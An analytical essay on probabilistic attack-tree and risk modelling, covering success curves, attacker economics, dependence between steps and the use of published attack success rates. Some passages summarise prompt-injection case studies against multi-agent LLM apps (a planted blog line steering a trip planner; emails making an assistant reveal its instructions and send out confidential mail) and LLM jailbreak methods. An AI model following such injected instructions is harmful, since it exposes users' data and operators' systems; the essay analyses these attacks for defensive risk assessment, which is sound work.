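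A small dataset could produce such a crossover. Suppose the hardest of a hundred prompts has a 0.001 chance of success per attempt. After several thousand attempts, almost all remaining failures are on this prompt, so the average failure rate falls exponentially, as it does for any single prompt. With more prompts, some would be harder still, and the power law would last longer. An attacker with one fixed goal faces one prompt, so the exponential formula applies, but the analyst doesn't know the chance of success per attempt in advance.

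*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) plots success against the computation the attacker spends instead of the number of separate attempts. Its targets are language models that classify text. If ρ is the success rate and κ the computation, the fitted curve is

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ × κᵃ

The left side is the odds of success. While success is rare, the success rate grows as κᵃ, and once failure is rare, the failure rate shrinks as κ⁻ᵃ, so a determines how much an attacker gains from a larger budget. Suppose an attack succeeds in 5% of cases and the attacker then spends a hundred times as much. The success rate rises to 84% with a = 1, but only to 34% with a = 0.5. Both are well below the 99.4% that the independence formula gives for a hundred tries.

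### Gains, penalties and the order of steps

Whether an attacker will keep trying depends on what success is worth. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, built this into the tree. Each leaf holds four numbers: the cost, the success probability p, the expected penalty after a success, π, and the expected penalty after a failure, π⁻. The attacker's gain is a single value for the whole tree. The expected outcome is

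Outcome = −Costs + p × (Gains − π) − (1 − p) × π⁻

A rational attacker does not attack if the outcome is negative. For example, an attack with a gain of $150,000, a cost of $14,000, a success probability of 0.1 and expected penalties of $2,000 after success and $1,000 after failure has an outcome of −$100. At an OR node, the attacker chooses the child with the highest outcome, and the node takes that child's values. At an AND node, the children's costs are added, their penalties after success are added, and their success probabilities are multiplied. The node's penalty after failure is an average over the ways in which at least one child can fail.

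Buldas and colleagues apply the method to a software company whose competitor wants to steal unfinished code and sell a product based on it, for a gain of $6 million. The competitor's best way to steal the code is to hire a robber, which gives the attack an expected outcome of $319,000 for the competitor. A $2 million security package would cut the robber's chance of breaking in from 0.5 to 0.25. The expected outcome would then fall to −$896,000, so Buldas and colleagues recommend the package.

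Their calculation charges the competitor for every step, including $1 million for building the product, even when the robbery has failed. *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* drops this assumption. Each leaf has a success probability and expected expenses, which are the step's cost plus the expected penalties. The attacker tries the steps in a fixed order, skips those that can no longer affect the result and stops once the result is certain. The success probability at an AND node is still the product of its children's probabilities, but each step's expenses are multiplied by the probability that the attacker reaches that step. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that the attacker never does worse this way than by launching all steps at once, and does strictly better if every step costs something.

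The order of steps reverses the recommendation for the software company. With the package in place, the competitor hires a robber ($110,000 in expected expenses), sends the robber in ($101,000), and starts building the product ($1.9 million) only with the code in hand:

| Step | Expected expenses | Chance of reaching the step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a robber | $110,000 | 1 | $110,000 |
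| Break in and take the code | $101,000 | 0.9 | $90,900 |
| Build the product | $1,900,000 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | $427,500 |

The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.225 × 0.9 = 0.2025. The outcome is 0.2025 × $6,000,000 − $628,400, or about $587,000, so the attack is still profitable after the company has spent $2 million to prevent it.

For a given order of steps, Jürgenson and Willemson's algorithm is fast. Finding the best order is much harder and, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, may take super-exponential time. Niitsoo (2010) showed that linear time is enough if the attacker considers the attacks in a goal-oriented way.

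### Repeating a failed step

In the serial model, an attacker who fails at a step can't try it again. The first fully adaptive model, by Buldas and Stepanenko, lets the attacker choose each next step based on earlier results but still doesn't allow retries. Lenin's doctoral thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (2015), traces how later models removed this restriction. In the infinite-repetition model, the attacker repeats a failed step until it works. If each try costs C and succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p tries and spends C/p on average. For the altered photo, that is $2 / 0.05 = $40.

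Buldas and Lenin (2013), in *New Efficient Utility Upper Bounds for the Fully Adaptive Model*, also let the attacker continue after being caught by paying the penalty. Every step then succeeds eventually, so only its expected expenses matter. A leaf's value is the expenses of one try divided by the success probability p. An AND node adds its children's values, and an OR node takes the smallest. These are Schneier's rules for minimum cost, applied to leaf values that already include the expenses of repeated tries.

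Lenin observes that the calculations grew harder as the models described real attackers more closely, and easier again once attackers could repeat steps without limit. He regards the unlimited attacker as a safe simplification, because an attack that is unprofitable for someone with endless money and patience is also unprofitable for a real attacker. However, a company that relies on this simplification may spend more on security than it needs to.

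That error can be very large if a leaf describes a fact instead of an action. Buldas and colleagues' tree also contains a network attack, in which the attacker must hire a hacker, a bug must exist, and the hacker must exploit it. They give the bug's existence a probability of 0.006 and no cost. Zero divided by 0.006 is zero, so under the rule for repeated steps the bug is free and certain to exist, and the theft seems to succeed for about $14,000. But searching again can't make a bug exist, so the attack's chance of success stays below 0.006 however much the attacker spends. The handbags that never pass are the same kind of case.

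Lenin also studied attackers with a limited budget λ. For a single step and a prize P, the attacker's expected profit is

(P − C/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^⌊λ/C⌋)

where ⌊λ/C⌋ is the number of tries the budget covers. The second factor is the campaign probability. It is positive whenever the attacker can pay for one try, so the budget changes the size of the profit but not whether there is one.

An AND node of two steps behaves differently, because the attacker may complete the first step and run out of money before completing the second. In Lenin's example, each step costs €2 per try and works with probability 0.3. With unlimited money, the attack is profitable if the prize is above €13.33. With money for only two tries, the prize must be above €28.89, and with money for nine tries, above €14.48. Since nobody can estimate the value of a stolen asset to within a euro, Lenin doubts that modelling budgets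 justifies the extra computation.

This argument concerns whether an attack is profitable, but an analyst may also want to know how likely it is to succeed. In the same example, an attacker who can afford five tries succeeds with probability 0.47, and one who can afford nine succeeds with probability 0.80. The break-even prize differs by only about €3 between the two. For a hospital or marketplace that expects attacks anyway, the difference in probability matters more.

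Lenin's formula also holds only if p stays the same after every failure. Suppose a counterfeiter earns $200 when a handbag gets through. If each $2 photo has a constant 0.05 chance of passing, its expected return is $10, so the counterfeiter keeps trying until one passes or the money runs out. Now suppose half the handbags can never pass and the other half pass with probability 0.1 per photo. The first photo still has a 0.05 chance, but each failure makes it more likely that the handbag can never pass. After 21 failures, the probability that it can pass is below 10%, so the next photo has less than a 1% chance and an expected return below $2. A rational counterfeiter stops there, having spent at most $42, and succeeds with probability 0.45.

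### Combining curves in a tree

When every leaf has a curve, the rule for combining curves at a node depends on which resource the attacker is spending. Time is the simpler case. If F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the probabilities that two independent steps have succeeded by time t, and the attacker works on both at once, an AND node multiplies the curves and an OR node gives 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)). At a SAND node, the second step starts when the first ends, so the node's curve is the distribution of the sum of the two durations. *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) extends this kind of analysis to trees with countermeasures.

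Money is harder to handle because both steps draw on the same budget. Suppose an attack needs two steps, each try at either step costs $2 and succeeds with probability 0.05, and the attacker has $200. The curve for each step alone gives a success probability of 0.994 at $200. Multiplying the two values gives 0.988, but that assumes the attacker can spend $200 on each step, or $400 in total. An attacker who sets aside $100 for each step succeeds with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85. An attacker who repeats the first step until it works and spends whatever is left on the second succeeds with probability 0.96.

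Even at an OR node, the attacker can need a plan, because the best choice can depend on the remaining budget. Lenin gives an example with two alternatives, one at €2 per try with a 0.3 chance of success and one at €3 with a 0.48 chance. The second has the lower expected cost per success, €6.25 against €6.67, and is the better choice for a large budget. With €4 left, however, the first is better, because the attacker can try it twice and has a 0.51 chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.48 for a single try at the second.

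Some leaves need a one-off payment, after which each try is cheap. The copy model in the marketplace tree is one example. It has a 0.6 chance of being a good copy, and if it is, each photo has a 0.3 chance of success. If the tries on a good copy are independent, the chance that at least one of n photos succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). This is 0.18 for one photo and 0.58 for ten, and it can't exceed 0.6 unless the attacker makes a second copy.

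An analyst can also keep a list of cost and probability pairs instead of a continuous curve. According to Copae and colleagues, Aslanyan and Nielson computed Pareto fronts between the attacker's cost and probability of success in attack-defense trees. On the altered-photo leaf, the list would have one pair for each number of photos, starting with ($2, 0.05) and ($4, 0.0975). An AND node combines every pair from one child with every pair from the other, adding the costs and multiplying the probabilities. The analyst then drops any pair if another pair costs less and has at least the same probability.

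The front for the whole marketplace depends heavily on the shape of the altered photo's success curve. If every handbag passes with probability 0.05 per try, the altered photo displaces the other routes, because spending $28 on it already gives a higher chance of success than the bribe does. If half the handbags never pass, the altered photo's chance of success reaches about 0.5 for $200 and then stops rising. The seller can raise the chance to about 0.67 by adding false reports and a copy model, for $4,700 in total. That figure assumes that the routes are independent, but the copy model may also fail on a handbag that the filter always recognises.

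The models differ in what the analyst has to supply:

| Model | On the leaf | At an AND node | Can the attacker repeat a failed step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-parameter tree (Buldas and colleagues) | cost, probability, two expected penalties | add costs, multiply probabilities | no |
| Serial model (Jürgenson and Willemson) | probability, expected expenses | multiply probabilities, count expenses only for steps reached | no |
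| First fully adaptive model (Buldas and Stepanenko) | cost, chances of success and failure, penalty if caught | the smallest child's value is an upper limit on the profit | no |
| Unlimited repetition (Buldas and Lenin) | expected expenses of one try divided by probability | add | yes, without limit |
| Limited budget (Lenin) | cost and probability of one try | recalculate after every try from the money left | until the money runs out |
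| Time-dependent tree (Arnold and colleagues) | distribution of the time to success | multiply curves, or add durations for steps in sequence | already in the curve |
| Cost-probability front | list of cost and probability pairs | add costs and multiply probabilities for every combination | one pair for each number of tries |

### The effort of measuring a curve

Measuring a curve takes more tests than measuring one rate, because the tester has to attack the same item repeatedly. But a small experiment is enough to reject the assumption that every item has the same chance of passing. The marketplace could take 100 handbags and try up to 20 photos of each, for at most 2,000 classifications. If every handbag passes at 0.05 per try, about 36 of them should fail every time. If half can never pass and the other half pass at 0.10 per try, about 56 should. Random variation would rarely produce a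 gap that large.

The same experiment shows that success curves extrapolate poorly. Under the Beta distribution in the table above, the expected number of handbags that fail 20 times is also 56. The two assumptions fit the data equally well, yet at a thousand photos they give success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90. *Escaping Alignment* describes a 2026 method that assumes a Beta distribution and extrapolates from a hundred attempts to a thousand. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the assumed distribution of the hardest items, about which a short test provides the least information.

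A tester who continues to a hundred photos per handbag can tell these two cases apart, because about 50 handbags would remain blocked in one and about 29 in the other. This takes at most 10,000 classifications, a tenth of the number needed for a 100-query attack on a thousand images. For budgets larger than those tested, the analyst can use the last measured success rate as a lower limit, since more tries never reduce the chance of at least one success. For the upper limit, the analyst can fit several distributions and report the range.

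Poisoning is slower to test, but the attacker also gets fewer tries than one who can submit a hundred photos a day. If the model is retrained monthly, a seller who files false reports has twelve chances a year, so the analyst needs a curve with only twelve points.

Rare successes are the hardest to rule out. If an attack has the same chance of success on every independent try and fails all 1,000 times, that chance could still be as high as about 0.003, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who also makes 1,000 tries could then succeed at least once with a probability anywhere between 0 and 0.95. To show at the same confidence level that a campaign of n tries has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 60 × n tries without a success, or about 6,000 for a campaign of 100 tries.

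### Attempts that give the attacker away

Lenin himself objects to unlimited repetition because every further try increases the risk of detection, and at some point a real attacker withdraws. The infinite-repetition model can represent part of this, because it ends the attack when the attacker is caught. If each try succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker caught with probability d, the campaign's probability of success can't exceed p / (p + d). If each altered photo has a 1% chance of getting the seller permanently banned from the marketplace, the probability that at least one of the hundred photos succeeds falls from 0.994 to 0.83. If the chance of a ban is 5%, the limit is 0.5.

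A ban works this way only if the seller can't come back. Old seller accounts cost $20 each in the earlier example, so if 1% of photos lead to a ban, replacing accounts adds an average of 20 cents to each try. The expected cost of getting one handbag accepted rises from $40 to $44, or to $60 if 5% of photos lead to a ban. When the seller can buy new accounts, detection makes the attack more expensive but doesn't limit its probability of success, so the analyst should add the expected cost of replacement accounts to the leaf.

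Repeated attempts help less with the bribe. A reviewer who refuses may report the offer, and the marketplace can then warn the others, so a second offer is riskier than the first and may be less likely to work. The seller can post a hundred photos but probably can't approach that many reviewers. The success curve for this leaf levels off after one or two tries, so a single probability describes the leaf almost as well as the curve does.

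## The case for graphs and Bayesian networks instead of trees

Suppose a counterfeiter has two different attacks on the marketplace's filter, and there is a 0.5 chance that the marketplace retrained the filter this month. If it did, both attacks fail. If it didn't, each succeeds with probability 0.4. Each attack therefore has an overall chance of 0.2, and anyone who tested either one over many months would confirm that figure. An analyst who enters 0.2 on both leaves still gets the wrong totals:

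| | Calculated as if independent | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| At least one succeeds | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32 |

Measuring the leaves better can't correct this, because the leaf values are already right and the tree leaves out the shared cause. When steps succeed and fail together, the independence formula gives too high a value at an OR node and too low a value at an AND node. The error grows with the number of steps. With ten such attacks to choose from, the formula gives 0.89 and the true value is 0.50. If an attacker needs five such steps to succeed, the formula gives 0.00032 and the true value is 0.005, about 16 times as high. The AND error is more dangerous for a defender, who may rely on several obstacles and assume that they fail independently.

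### Shared causes in attacks on models

Several attacks on machine learning start from the same copy of the target model. The survey *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* describes attackers using copies for poisoning as well as evasion. A poisoner uses the copy to calculate which samples to slip into the training data. Suppose the counterfeiter has a 0.6 chance of building a good copy, and a good copy gives a 0.3 chance of evasion and a 0.25 chance of poisoning. The chance that both work is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.045. Multiplying the two routes' probabilities, 0.18 and 0.15, as if they were independent gives only 0.027.

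Copies are useful because adversarial examples transfer. As *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* explains, an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task, even if they use a different algorithm or different training data. Transfer makes adding a second model a weaker defence. Suppose the marketplace buys another filter, and each filter lets through 5% of altered photos. If the filters erred independently, one altered photo in 400 would pass both, but if half the photos that pass the first filter also pass the second, one in 40 would. The marketplace can learn how many pass both only by testing the two filters on the same altered photos.

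### Steps that appear once

When two branches share a step, the tree becomes a graph and the bottom-up calculation can fail, as it did in the turnstile example. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues explain that the calculation at each node uses only information about the steps below it, so it can't account for a neighbouring node that relies on the same step.

The direct way to get the correct probability is to list every combination of leaves, keep those that reach the goal and add up their probabilities. Twenty leaves have more than a million combinations. A binary decision diagram usually shortens the work. It takes the leaves one at a time in a fixed order and merges questions that have the same consequences. Here is the diagram for the counterfeiter who needs fifty seller accounts for both the copy model and the false reports:

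```
Do the accounts stay open? (0.8)
 ├─ no:  the attack fails
 └─ yes: Does the copy route work? (0.225)
          ├─ yes: the attack succeeds
          └─ no:  Do the false reports work? (0.25)
                   ├─ yes: the attack succeeds
                   └─ no:  the attack fails
```

The analyst starts with the last question, whose value is 0.25. The value of the copy question is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.25 = 0.419, and the value of the accounts question is 0.8 × 0.419 = 0.335, which is correct. Each path through the diagram includes the accounts question at most once, so the accounts' probability counts only once, even if the original tree lists them under both routes.

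The same diagram gives minimum costs. In the turnstile example, the first question is whether the intruder has the forged badge. The break-in costs $100 with the badge and $110 without it, so the minimum is the correct $100.

Once the diagram exists, the calculation takes time proportional to the diagram's size, which can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues reduce the work by separately calculating any part of the graph that connects to the rest only through its own top node. A decision diagram ignores the order of steps, so they leave an efficient general method for graphs with both shared steps and SAND nodes as an open problem. The copy model creates this combination, because making it is a shared step that must come first. An analyst who wants only the probability of success can treat the SAND node as an ordinary AND node, but the minimum time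 depends on the order.

### Joining a tree to a Bayesian network

In the first example, retraining stops both attacks completely, so a shared leaf, "the filter has not been retrained", could represent it. If retraining instead lowered each attack's chance from 0.4 to 0.1, a Bayesian network could represent it as a node with arrows to the two attacks. Each attack would have a small table giving its chance as 0.4 without retraining and 0.1 with it. Since the chance of retraining is 0.5, each attack would have an overall chance of 0.25. Both would succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.085, compared with 0.0625 if the attacks were independent.

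Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer (2014), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, combine a Bayesian network with an attack-defense tree. The tree determines which combinations of attacks and countermeasures reach the goal, and the network gives the probability of each combination. Adding the probabilities of the combinations that reach the goal gives the probability of the goal. The tree stays readable because the network represents the dependencies between actions. To make the sum manageable, they use Bayesian network inference algorithms and encoding techniques from constraint reasoning.

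New evidence can also update the probabilities in a network. In the first example, suppose the marketplace learns that one of the two attacks has failed. The probability that the filter was retrained rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so the other attack's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.15. If the first attack succeeds, the filter can't have been retrained, and the second attack's chance rises to 0.4. In an ordinary tree, the leaf would stay at 0.2 in both cases. The repeated photos of one handbag are related in the same way.

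Security analysts already use this kind of updating for computer networks, where an alarm on one machine changes the estimated risk to others. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) applies exact algorithms to these updates and reports that they used less time and memory than earlier approaches on artificially generated graphs.

The drawback of Bayesian networks is that they need many probabilities. A node that depends on five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination of causes. An operator who has measured an attack once, on one version of the model, has only one of the 32.

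### An attack graph for a production system

Attack graphs represent shared steps without full tables. MulVAL, an open-source tool for computer networks, generates them automatically. The analyst enters facts about the system, such as which ports a firewall leaves open, and rules for what each attack requires and what the attacker gains from it. The tool applies the rules until they produce no new results. A rule works as an AND node over its requirements, and a result that several rules can produce works as an OR node.

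Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the electronics company NEC wrote the survey mentioned above and extended MulVAL to machine learning. Their rule for black-box evasion has five requirements: a malicious party, a model, a weakness to evasion, access to the model's decisions, and knowledge of the model's task. Their rule for poisoning using a copy of the model has ten requirements, including write access to the training data and a model that the operator keeps retraining.

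For conventional flaws, the probability comes from the attack complexity in CVSS version 2: 0.71 for low, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. For attacks on models, the researchers assign the same three values according to a grade of attack performance from their own scoring system, which they built from the judgements of eight experts. All other facts get probability 1. An AND node multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, and an OR node combines them by inclusion-exclusion, which adds the probabilities of the alternatives and subtracts their overlaps. The risk is the likelihood times the impact.

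The researchers tried this on a fictional company with a public prediction service, a web server, a database of training data, and a training server that deploys a new model every hour. They compared two ways to evade the model:

| Path | Probabilities | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the service and alter the input | evasion 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Break into the web server, then the database, then poison the training data | 0.71, 0.61, poisoning 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

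They conclude that the company should close the query path first, although poisoning does more damage. That ranking depends on giving the poisoning attack, which has low performance, a value of 0.35. But the published equation assigns 0.71 to low performance and 0.35 to high, apparently carried over from the CVSS scale, where low complexity makes an attack easier. With 0.71, the poisoning path's risk would also be 0.2, and the company would have no reason to close either path first. The scale also can't go below 0.35, so it can't represent the marketplace's altered photo at 0.05.

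The independence formula works in this example because the two paths share no uncertain step. It would fail if the company had two vulnerable databases, both reachable only through the same web server. Each path to the training data would have probability 0.71 × 0.61 = 0.433. Inclusion-exclusion, with each overlap calculated as a product, gives 0.68 for at least one path succeeding, but the true value is 0.71 × (1 − 0.39²) = 0.60. If the attacker needed both databases, the product would be 0.19 and the true value 0.26. Drawing a graph doesn't by itself correct this error, because the calculation still passes the web server's probability up both branches even though the graph contains the server only once.

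### ATAG and its multiplied scores

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Each agent is a language model with its own task and tools. ATAG starts from a description of the agents, the links between them and the model each one runs on, whereas MATRA's trees start from harm to the business.

The probabilities come from a database of 44 records on 37 versions of language models, which the researchers compiled from three papers and their own attacks. A record can include the attack success rate its source reports. A rule's score is the product of the scores of its requirements, and a goal takes the highest score among the rules that lead to it. ATAG then ranks paths by the score of their final goal. It also scores individual agents by multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of interactions, which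 gives a ranking score that can exceed 1.

The first case study is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. An attacker adds a line to the user's request that recommends a particular blog. The first agent passes the line on, the second reads the blog, whose hidden text praises a place the attacker chose, and the third adds that place to the itinerary. In the second case study, the attacker sends an email assistant one email that gets it to reveal its instructions, then another that tells it to search the mailbox for subjects such as "Confidential" and send back what it finds. ATAG generated graphs that contain both attacks.

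All the agents in both applications run on GPT-4o-mini, so the steps of an attack share a cause. If each of the three steps in the trip planner succeeds in half of all cases, the product of the rates is 0.125. But suppose some wordings work better than others on this model, so that each step succeeds with probability 0.9 for half the wordings and 0.1 for the rest. The average per step is still 0.5, but the chance that all three succeed is 0.5 × (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.365, nearly three times the product. Multiplying would be correct if each rate were measured on cases in which the earlier steps had already succeeded. However, most of the papers that report rates give them for attacks on a single model on its own.

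The email assistant example has a second error, which is that some steps are counted more than once. Stealing data there takes six distinct steps, starting with an injection into the first agent. In Gandhi and colleagues' rules, the final step requires that injection directly and also requires two other results that depend on it. The final product therefore includes the injection's success rate four times and the rate for the next step, fetching the malicious email, twice. If every step succeeded with probability 0.8 and the rules added no factors of their own, the path would score 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. Counting each step once gives 0.8⁶ = 0.26. If one weakness of the model decided all six steps, the true chance would be 0.8.

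ATAG's multiplied scores therefore don't avoid the problem of dependence, and on this path they make it worse. Taking the maximum at each goal avoids inflating the score by adding overlapping alternatives, but it ignores the attacker's benefit from having several ways in. Long paths score too low, so the ranking favours short ones. Gandhi and colleagues report no path scores for either case study, and their database has no success rate for the attack that reveals the assistant's instructions. The graphs are more dependable than the scores. They show, for example, that both attacks start at an agent that doesn't check its input.

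### Expert estimates with ranges

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, handle uncertain numbers the most carefully of the three in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They study harm that people do with the help of AI, mainly cyberattacks, rather than attacks on a model, but their calculation has the same form. The yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. They break the chance of success into steps.

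For each step, experts see a task from a standard AI benchmark and estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed using a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their estimates and may revise them. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also try using language models as the experts.

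To test human review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, together with the reasons given, and sent them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer and one model. It shows that he noticed planted errors, but gives little evidence of how accurate the other nine estimates were.

A Bayesian network combines the estimates. Inside it, the steps form small trees with AND and OR nodes, plus a third type for alternatives that exclude each other, such as smuggling data out over the network or on a USB stick. Murray and colleagues handle dependence in several ways:

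- The estimate for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.
- A common cause, such as the attacker's skill, can become a parent of every step it affects.
- If two paths share a step, the calculation treats that step once instead of combining the paths' totals.
- Paths without a shared step count as independent.

They leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose it is equally likely that there are 100 attackers with a 0.1 chance each or 200 with a 0.2 chance each. The expected number of successes is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25, but multiplying the averages gives only 150 × 0.15 = 22.5. The "leak" is the chance that an attacker succeeds in a way that the model doesn't contain. They also set this to zero, so a missing path lowers the total unnoticed.

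They use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the ranges through the network. The computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and the analyst knows only that each has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. The average result is 0.09, and nine out of ten results fall between about 0.025 and 0.19. Multiplying the midpoints, 0.3 × 0.3, also gives 0.09 but doesn't show this spread.

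Estimates can also depend on each other, because an expert who overrates attackers probably does so at every step. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a 0.1 probability of success while another gives each 0.5. If the simulation picks a random expert separately for each step, the average probability that both succeed is 0.09. If it uses the same expert for both steps, the probability is 0.01 or 0.25, which averages 0.13. To preserve this dependence, Murray and colleagues draw all values from one expert at a time. Their ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they expect to underestimate the risk where a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such cases separately.

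### What a plain tree can still do

Murray and colleagues write that attack trees are weaker at representing shared causes and uncertain inputs, but they keep tree fragments inside their network and credit trees with a transparent breakdown of causes. A marketplace manager can read the four routes to a counterfeit listing and notice if one is missing. A wrong entry in a table with 32 rows is much harder to notice. A tree with ten leaves needs ten probabilities, but if each leaf depended on the same two yes-or-no causes, the analyst would need four per leaf and two for the causes, or 42 in total.

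A tree can handle ranges of values without becoming a network. A simulation can recalculate a tree thousands of times as easily as it recalculates a graph, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that the ordinary bottom-up calculation works with sets of possible values.

The error from ignoring dependence can also be small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Sharing the fifty accounts lowered the counterfeiter's chance of success by only about one percentage point, while the uncertainty in the bribe estimate could change the probability at the root of the marketplace tree by 25 points. An analyst with a day to work on the tree should first find out more about the bribe.

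An analyst who doesn't know the shared causes can still limit the error by calculating the tree twice. The first calculation uses the independence formulas. The second takes the minimum at AND nodes and the maximum at OR nodes, as if a single circumstance decided everything. For the two attacks on the filter, the chance that both succeed is then between 0.04 and 0.2, and the chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.2 and 0.36. The true values, 0.08 and 0.32, are within these ranges. For the four routes of the marketplace tree, the range is 0.5 to 0.69.

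In trees with both kinds of node, the analyst has to carry the lower and upper values up the tree together, and the range widens quickly. The six-step attack on the email assistant could have any chance of success between 0.26 and 0.8, which is too wide a range to rank it against another path.

The range is also valid only if the shared causes help or hinder all the attacks alike. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiment, adversarial training stopped most attacks prepared on a copy but made one query attack more successful. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the developers used adversarial training. One attack works with probability 0.4 if they did and never if they didn't, and the other works with probability 0.4 if they didn't and never if they did. Both leaves still get 0.2, but the probability that at least one attack succeeds is now 0.4, above the upper limit of 0.36.

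If the analyst knows the most important shared cause, a tree is still enough. The analyst calculates the tree once for each state of the cause and averages the results. The chance that at least one of the two attacks on the filter succeeds is 0 after retraining and 0.64 without it, so the average is 0.32. Each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number of calculations. An analyst can do this by hand for two or three causes, and beyond that Bayesian network software does the same averaging more efficiently.

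## Whether published attack results can fill in a tree

To fill in a leaf, an analyst needs the chance that a particular attacker, with a stated budget, completes one step against one system. A published result usually gives the share of test cases in which an attack worked on a different model. Analysts who put measured error rates on leaves use that share to estimate the chance. The quality of the estimate depends on what the experimenter counted as a success, which differs between extraction, poisoning and evasion.

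### Three quantities called success

Researchers use the word "success" for the share of inputs that an attacker can break at all, the chance that one try works, and the chance that a whole campaign reaches the attacker's real goal. These can differ widely. Chu and colleagues tried to jailbreak Llama 2, a language model from Meta, by rewording forbidden requests, and their best method broke 88% of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this figure counts a request as broken if any of about fifty tries worked. Chu and colleagues also sent each request once without rewording it, and the model complied with 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request fifty times, with a setting that makes the answers more random, the model complied at least once with 83%.

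| What the leaf stands for | Value |
|---|---|
| One try with an unaltered request | 0.31 |
| Up to fifty tries with an unaltered request | 0.83 |
| Up to about fifty tries with a jailbreak | 0.88 |
| Share of requests that enough tries would break | at least 0.88 |
| Up to about fifty tries, and the attacker can use the answer (if half the answers are usable) | 0.44 |

Most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.88 comes from the number of tries, not from the rewording. An analyst who has only the 0.88 can't work back to the chance of success on one try, because some requests are easier to break than others. If all were equally easy, 0.88 within fifty tries would mean about 0.04 per try. But the unaltered requests worked 31% of the time on a single try, and 17% of them still failed after fifty.

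The last row is an assumption, because the experiments didn't measure usefulness. The test requests were also a poor basis for estimating it. In the category of political activities, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. That rate therefore can't be used as the value of a leaf labelled "obtain forbidden political material".

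Maloyan proves a relation between two of the quantities, for models with a fixed set of answers and attacks that change an input only slightly. If the model makes no harmful mistakes on unaltered inputs, the average success rate of a set of attacks can't exceed the share of inputs for which some permitted change would alter the model's decision. The measured rate is therefore a lower limit on what a perfect attacker could reach. If a tester's attacks fool a filter on 20% of photos, but some permitted change would work on 60%, a leaf gets 0.2 for an attacker as good as the tester and could need up to 0.6 for a much better one.

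### When two rates are comparable

Taking the maximum at an OR node compares the attack success rates of its children, so those rates must measure the same thing. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each experiment measures its quantity accurately.

Their main example breaks the first condition. Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on a larger Llama 2 model. Generation exploitation, which varies the settings that control the randomness of the answers, succeeded at a rate of 0.89. Greedy coordinate gradient, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded at a rate of 0.31. But they collected 392 answers per request for generation exploitation and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while they collected a single answer per request for greedy coordinate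 gradient. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer succeeds at least once in 392 answers with probability 0.98. An analyst who entered 0.89 and 0.31 under an OR node would conclude that greedy coordinate gradient didn't matter, although it had far fewer tries.

Errors in scoring break the second condition. For most language-model attacks, a program called a judge decides whether an answer counts as a success. If t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

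measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The formula gives these values if the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other. An analyst who knows t and f for each system can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (t − f), which gives 0.5 in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report a judge's errors separately for each system and attack, but few do.

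Judge errors distort leaves with low success rates the most. If a judge counts 5% of failures as successes, an attack that never works gets a rate of 0.05, the same value as the altered photo in the marketplace tree. An image filter leaves less room for this error because it either accepts a photo or blocks it. The analyst still has to decide whether the altered photo shows the handbag well enough to sell the bag.

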